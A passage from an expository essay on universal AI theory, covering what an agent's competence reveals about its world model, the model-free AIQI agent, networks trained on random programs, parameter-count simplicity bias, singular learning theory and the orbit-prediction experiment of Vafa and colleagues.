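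If *p* is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, then 100 attempts determine *p* to within 0.07, and 10,000 attempts to within 0.007. Even if the robot succeeds only half as often as it could (δ = 0.5), 100 attempts determine *p* to within 0.1. Deeper goals involve more attempts, so an agent that can handle them must encode more accurate probabilities.

Goals that take a single step reveal much less. A robot that only has to reach a neighbouring tile in one move must know which action is most likely to get it there, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover a useful model from the choices of an agent competent only at such goals.

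The theorem concerns prediction, and the questioner recovers only the probabilities of moving between states that they already know how to describe, so the method cannot discover an ontology. The method does not require examining the agent's internals, so it is compatible with Wyeth's view that networks are nearly black boxes. The theorem does not cover the worlds in AIXI's class, where no state ever repeats and a robot that falls into a trap cannot return to the start to try again.

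### An optimal agent that predicts only its rewards

AIQI, short for "Universal AI with Q-Induction", seems to show that a capable learner need not build a world model. *A Model-Free Universal AI* presents it as the first model-free agent proven to be optimal in the long run in general environments. AIQI applies universal induction to its own future rewards, without simulating the world or planning ahead. The return of an action is the discounted total reward that follows it, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIQI keeps a Bayesian mixture of hypotheses, each of which maps a history and an action to a probability distribution over the return. In each cycle it acts at random with a small fixed probability τ, and otherwise takes the action with the highest predicted return.

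Delayed returns complicate AIQI's learning. If it measures returns over 66 cycles, the return of its latest action will not be available for another 65. It therefore keeps many separate mixtures and uses them in rotation. Each mixture predicts only at widely spaced cycles, so all its earlier returns are available by the time it predicts again.

For any margin ε, one can choose AIQI's settings so that, with probability one, its expected future reward eventually stays within ε of the best possible from its current position. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and an ε of 0.1, the theorem allows AIQI to act at random in one cycle in a thousand, predict returns over 66 cycles in steps of 0.001, and rotate among 104 mixtures.

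The proof first shows that the predicted returns converge to the true returns of AIQI's own policy. Because AIQI keeps trying every action, its predictions also become accurate for short departures from its usual behaviour. Once the predictions are accurate, AIQI can gain very little by changing any one action. If no single change can noticeably improve a policy, either now or in the situations it might soon reach, the policy must be close to optimal.

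AIXI does not have this guarantee. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that for any margin below 1/4, no deterministic policy can satisfy it in every computable environment. AIQI's advantage over AIXI comes from random exploration, which can also lead it into traps, as it can other asymptotically optimal agents. If one of two available actions always leads to a trap, an AIQI with the settings above will enter the trap after about 2,000 cycles on average and still be optimal under the theorem.

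AIQI also needs a grain of truth, meaning that its hypothesis class must contain the true distribution of its returns, which depends on how AIQI itself will act. A reflective oracle can provide such a class, as it did for Self-AIXI, so AIQI is no easier to build than the agents it resembles.

Predicting returns instead of percepts makes AIQI worse at learning from other agents' experience. Suppose turning left leads to a room with two boxes, one with a reward of 1 and the other empty, while turning right gives a reward of 0.6. AIQI and AIXI each learn from a long record of another agent that turned both ways and opened each box half the time. The average return after turning left was 0.5, so AIQI learns to turn right. AIXI learns what each box contains, so it turns left and opens the one with the reward. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proves that for some classes of environments and some recorded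 policies, AIQI fails to find a near-optimal policy even though there is one that would succeed throughout the class. AIXI succeeds in all such cases by Hutter's 2002 theorem.

### Why both results can be true

The two theorems are compatible because AIQI has only one goal. Suppose an agent earns its reward by sorting parcels beside a window. AIXI's mixture predicts both the parcels and the weather outside, since its percepts include both. AIQI can earn as much reward without being able to predict the weather, and no one could recover a weather forecast from its choices. Richens and colleagues' theorem does not apply to AIQI here, because sorting parcels does not require competence at goals that involve the weather.

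Suppose the designers periodically display a new goal in AIQI's observations and reward it for success. If AIQI becomes nearly optimal at all these goals, and the world meets the theorem's other conditions, a questioner can recover the world's transition probabilities from AIQI's choices. AIQI would still have no separate model of its percepts, but its predicted returns for different goals would together encode one. The theorem about general agents does not contradict *A Model-Free Universal AI*, which claims only that optimality does not require an "explicit" world model.

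AIQI's margin of error limits how much such a questioner can learn. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal that takes 22 cycles and then gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle is worth only $0.9^{22}$, or about 0.098, at the start. An AIQI with an ε of 0.1 may ignore that goal and still satisfy its theorem. Recovering an accurate world model requires deep goals, so it also requires an agent with a discount factor high enough and an ε small enough that it can't ignore them.

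A return-predictor may also contain a detailed simulation, since "model-free" describes only what AIQI's hypotheses predict, not how they predict it. For example, the shortest program that predicts the pay for sorting parcels might have to simulate the conveyor belt, the labels and the supervisor, even though it outputs only the pay.

### Training networks on random programs

AIXI and AIQI are mathematical definitions, so they cannot show what a trained network learns. A network can predict well on sequences like its training data without preferring simple explanations of new ones. It can also prefer simple explanations without dividing the world into the kinds of things that people or physicists would recognise. Studies of networks usually test for good prediction, a simplicity bias or a rich ontology, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

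In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues generated random programs, ran each for a limited time, and trained networks to predict the outputs one symbol at a time. The networks included Transformers, the design behind most language models. Larger networks generally came closer to ideal prediction, and training on these outputs also helped them predict other kinds of sequences.

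The earlier learner with three hypotheses shows why this training should produce something like Solomonoff induction. Suppose each training sequence comes from the alternating source with probability 1/2, the all-zeros source with probability 1/4, or a fair coin with probability 1/4. On average, 14 of every 16 sequences will begin with 0: eight alternating ones, four of all zeros and two from the coin. Of those 14, five continue with another 0. The network minimises its log loss by giving a second 0 a probability of 5/14, the same value that Bayes' rule gave. It can learn to do this without being given a description of the three sources. If random programs generate the sequences instead, the best possible predictor is a version of Solomonoff's mixture that excludes programs too slow for the time limit.

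The same reasoning may explain how language models learn from examples in their input, an ability called in-context learning. The model's weights stay fixed while it reads, but its predictions improve as the examples narrow down what kind of text it is reading. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues argued in 2022 that this resembles Bayesian inference, and Jun Wan and Lingrui Mei argued in 2025 that it resembles Solomonoff induction. The claim about Solomonoff induction needs more evidence, because a network trained on only three sources would also appear to apply Bayes' rule, even though its hypothesis class would be tiny.

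Being close to the universal mixture on average is also much weaker than having its guarantees. A source with a 30-bit program comes up only about once in a billion training sequences. If a network's average excess loss is a thousandth of a bit, all of it could in principle come from losing about a million bits on this one source. The universal mixture would lose at most about 30 bits more than a predictor that knew the source. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that a predictor can be within η of the universal mixture on average, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, and still have an error of the order of $\eta \cdot 2^K$ on some source of complexity *K*. The theorem does not show that trained networks fail in this way.

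Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, replaced the fixed supply of random programs with a second network, the generator. The generator writes programs, a computer runs them, and the learner trains on the resulting byte sequences. The generator's reward depends on how useful each sequence is to the learner at its current stage. Cowsik and colleagues measure this by comparing the change a sequence would make to the learner's weights with the weights' recent changes. The reward is high when the two point in similar directions, which steers the generator towards programs at the edge of what the learner can predict.

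Both networks start with random weights, and neither trains on natural data. As Cowsik and colleagues used more computing power, the learner's loss on several natural datasets fell along a predictable curve. The learner could also learn new tasks from examples without any change to its weights. Peter Bloem found in 2025 that pretraining a network on random computations helped it learn faster from real data and generalise better.

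These results suggest that program outputs share useful structure with natural data. But a predictable fall in loss does not show how far the learner is from universal induction. The generator also keeps changing which programs the learner sees, so the learner has no fixed prior to approximate.

Ebtekar and colleagues add that the training data cannot explain everything these networks do. By the No Free Lunch argument, a network that fits all its training sequences may still do anything on other inputs. For example, the network trained on three sources could be given 011 repeated for 60 symbols. The coin would produce a run like this less than once in $10^{17}$ sequences, so the training data almost certainly contained none. A network that recognises the pattern and one that keeps giving even odds would therefore have practically the same training loss. Which one training produces depends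 on a bias the network had before training.

### Why a network might prefer simple functions

Theorems show that a large enough neural network can approximate any function. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that histograms can do this too, so it does not by itself explain the success of neural networks, although people often credit it. A class that contains every function generalises only if some functions get more weight than others. In a neural network, these weights may come from the number of parameter settings that produce each function.

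Take a network with one unit and two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$$

and 0 otherwise, where each of $w_1$, $w_2$ and *b* is −1, 0 or 1. There are 27 settings and 16 possible functions from two such inputs to one output. Sixteen of the settings produce one of the two constant functions, "always 0" and "always 1". The other 11 settings produce 11 different functions, and three functions are out of reach.

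This unevenness allows some learning. Suppose the training data show that the output is 0 when both inputs are 0 and when both are 1. Fourteen settings fit, and 13 of them also give 0 when only $x_1$ is 1. A learner that picks a fitting setting at random therefore predicts 0 with probability 13/14. A learner that gives equal weight to all 16 functions would predict 0 with probability 1/2.

Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved a related result for much larger networks in 2024. In a wide feedforward network, which passes information through its layers once, a disproportionate share of the parameter settings produce functions that a much narrower network could also compute. This helps explain why networks generalised well in experiments where researchers tried random settings until one fitted the training data.

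A narrow network differs from a short program because a short program can repeat an instruction a million times, whereas a feedforward network performs a fixed number of steps. Small feedforward networks can represent small circuits, and adding recurrence and an external memory lets a network run any program. Transformers that write out intermediate steps come closer to this ability. Ebtekar and colleagues consider it an open question whether the bias extends to all short programs, and what it implies for practical training, which follows the slope of the loss instead of trying settings at random.

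Arthur Jacot proposed a different mechanism in 2026. Under certain assumptions, one measure of the size of a network's weights is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit computing the same function. Training that kept this measure small would favour small circuits, but it is not yet clear whether practical training does so.

### What the singular integrals theorem proves

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect the number of settings that fit the data with the length of a program. They consider any statistical model with continuous parameters that a computer can evaluate, provided that its probabilities never come too close to zero and vary smoothly enough with the parameters. A Bayesian who uses the model averages the probability of the data over all parameter settings, weighted by a prior. This average is the evidence, $Z_n$, for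 *n* observations:

$$Z_n = \int \varphi(w) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid w)\, dw$$

Here $\varphi(w)$ is the prior density of the setting *w*, and $p(z_i \mid w)$ is the probability of the *i*-th observation under that setting. The evidence is a Bayesian mixture like AIXI's, but it averages over a continuum of settings instead of a list of programs.

The difficulty is to find one fixed program that reproduces this average for every *n*. Choosing a setting exactly would take infinitely many random bits before the first output. Troiani and Murfet's program instead starts with the whole parameter space and chooses smaller and smaller cells at random as it goes. At step *t* it uses the centre of the current cell, which is close enough to every other setting in the cell that the logarithm of the next observation's probability changes by at most $1/t^2$. These errors add up to at most $\pi^2/6$,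 or about 1.64, however long the program runs. If $P(z)$ is the probability that its output begins with the data *z*, then

$$e^{-\pi^2/6}\, Z_n \;\le\; P(z) \;\le\; e^{\pi^2/6}\, Z_n$$

so the two never differ by more than a factor of about 5.2.

Solomonoff's mixture *M* includes this program, so by dominance it gives the data at least a fixed fraction of $Z_n$. Singular learning theory already describes how $Z_n$ behaves. For *n* independent observations $X^n$ from a fixed source, and under the theory's usual conditions, Troiani and Murfet obtain

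$$\ln\frac{1}{M(X^n)} \;\le\; S_n + \lambda \ln n - (m-1)\ln(\ln n) + C_n$$

where ln is the natural logarithm, $S_n$ is the total loss of the best setting on the data, and $C_n$ is an error that does not grow systematically with *n*. The number λ is the learning coefficient, and *m* is a whole number called its multiplicity.

The learning coefficient measures how quickly the share of nearly optimal weight settings shrinks as the standard for "nearly" gets stricter. Suppose a model has two weights, each between 0 and 1. If its error is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, a low error requires both weights to be close to zero, and about 0.008% of settings have an error below 1/10,000. If its error is $(w_1w_2)^2$, one very small weight is enough, and about 5.6% of settings fall below the same threshold. The learning coefficient is 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second.

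In a regular model, where a single parameter setting is best and the error rises in every direction around it, λ is half the number of parameters. With 1,000 parameters and a million observations, the term $\lambda \ln n$ comes to about 10,000 bits. If many settings work equally well and λ is only 20, it comes to about 400 bits. A function that occupies a large region of parameter space can therefore have a short description, even if the network has many weights.

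The theorem gives only an upper bound, so programs unrelated to the model may describe the data even more briefly. It compares Solomonoff's mixture with an exact Bayesian average over settings, and does not show which setting a training procedure will find. It supports the idea that the two notions of simplicity are related, but does not establish whether trained networks have a simplicity bias.

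### A preference that training failed to satisfy

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, tried to put a preference for short programs directly into a Transformer's training objective. Their objective is the length of a message that conveys the labels *Y* of a dataset to someone who already has the inputs *X*. The message first describes the network and then corrects its mistakes:

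$$-\log_2 \alpha(h) - \log_2 p(Y \mid X; h)$$

Here *h* is a setting of the network's weights and $\alpha(h)$ is its prior probability. Sending 1,000 yes-or-no labels directly takes 1,000 bits. If a network that takes 200 bits to describe gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the labels take another 152 bits, for a total of 352 bits.

The result depends on the prior over weights. Shaw and colleagues proved that some priors are asymptotically optimal, meaning that as the network's resources grow, its shortest message becomes at most a constant longer than that of any other two-part code. Their proof uses a compiler that turns programs into Transformer weights. Part of the network's input holds the program, and the other weights act as an interpreter that runs it. A program that needs more time requires more layers, and one that needs more memory requires a longer input. The prior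 can then assign each of these networks a code length based on the length of its program.

This proof covers only weights that the compiler can produce, so on its own it would not help anyone train a network. Shaw and colleagues also constructed an objective that ordinary training methods can work with, using a flexible prior that encourages weights to cluster around a few values. They proved that this objective can also be asymptotically optimal.

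They then tested it on an algorithmic task for which they had built a simple solution by hand. The objective favoured this solution, which generalised well to new inputs. But standard training methods that started from random weights failed to find it.

Unlike the experiments with random programs, this one tests simplicity directly, and it distinguishes what a network can represent from what it learns in training. The Transformer could represent the short solution, and that solution scored better on the training objective, but training produced a different one. This shows that a universal prior in the training objective is not enough to produce universal induction. The result covers only one kind of objective on one task, so it does not show that large networks lack a simplicity bias in general.

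### Predicting orbits without Newton

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts well also learns the right ontology. They trained a Transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict their positions very accurately. They then trained it further on a small amount of data to predict the gravitational force on a planet. A network that already used Newton's law to predict orbits should need few examples to learn this, since the law determines the force.

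The network did poorly. Vafa and colleagues also ran an automated search for formulas that fitted its force predictions. The formulas did not resemble Newton's law, in which the force falls with the square of the distance, and they differed between samples of solar systems. The researchers concluded that the network had learned rules of thumb for its original task instead of a general law.

In tests with the board game Othello, networks trained to predict legal moves tended to treat different positions as similar if they allowed the same next moves. This suggests that the networks mainly track what they need for the next prediction, even though the differences between such positions matter later in the game.

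The orbit experiment is strong evidence against inferring an ontology from accurate predictions, but weaker evidence against universal induction. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them by a force. For a single light planet around a star, a program that uses Kepler's rules and one that uses Newton's law output the same positions. AIXI would compare the two only by length, and neither has to output a force. The force on the planet is proportional to its mass, but the orbit is almost the same whatever that mass is, so positions alone don't determine the scale of the force. This could explain a network getting the scale wrong, but not its formula changing with the sample.

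More varied data would distinguish the two programs. When several heavy planets pull on one another, their paths are no longer exact ellipses, so a program that relies on Kepler's rules alone starts to make mistakes. A learner with a strong simplicity bias would then tend to prefer a law that covers every case over a long list of corrections. Vafa and colleagues' network showed no sign of having learned such a law, but it was trained only on orbits, whereas a general language model has also been trained on physics textbooks.

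A wider range of goals would also help, but in a different way. Suppose an agent could steer a satellite into any orbit a questioner named, in a world that met the conditions of Richens and colleagues' theorem. The questioner could then recover how the satellite moves after each engine firing and calculate the forces from that, even if nothing inside the agent corresponded to a force.
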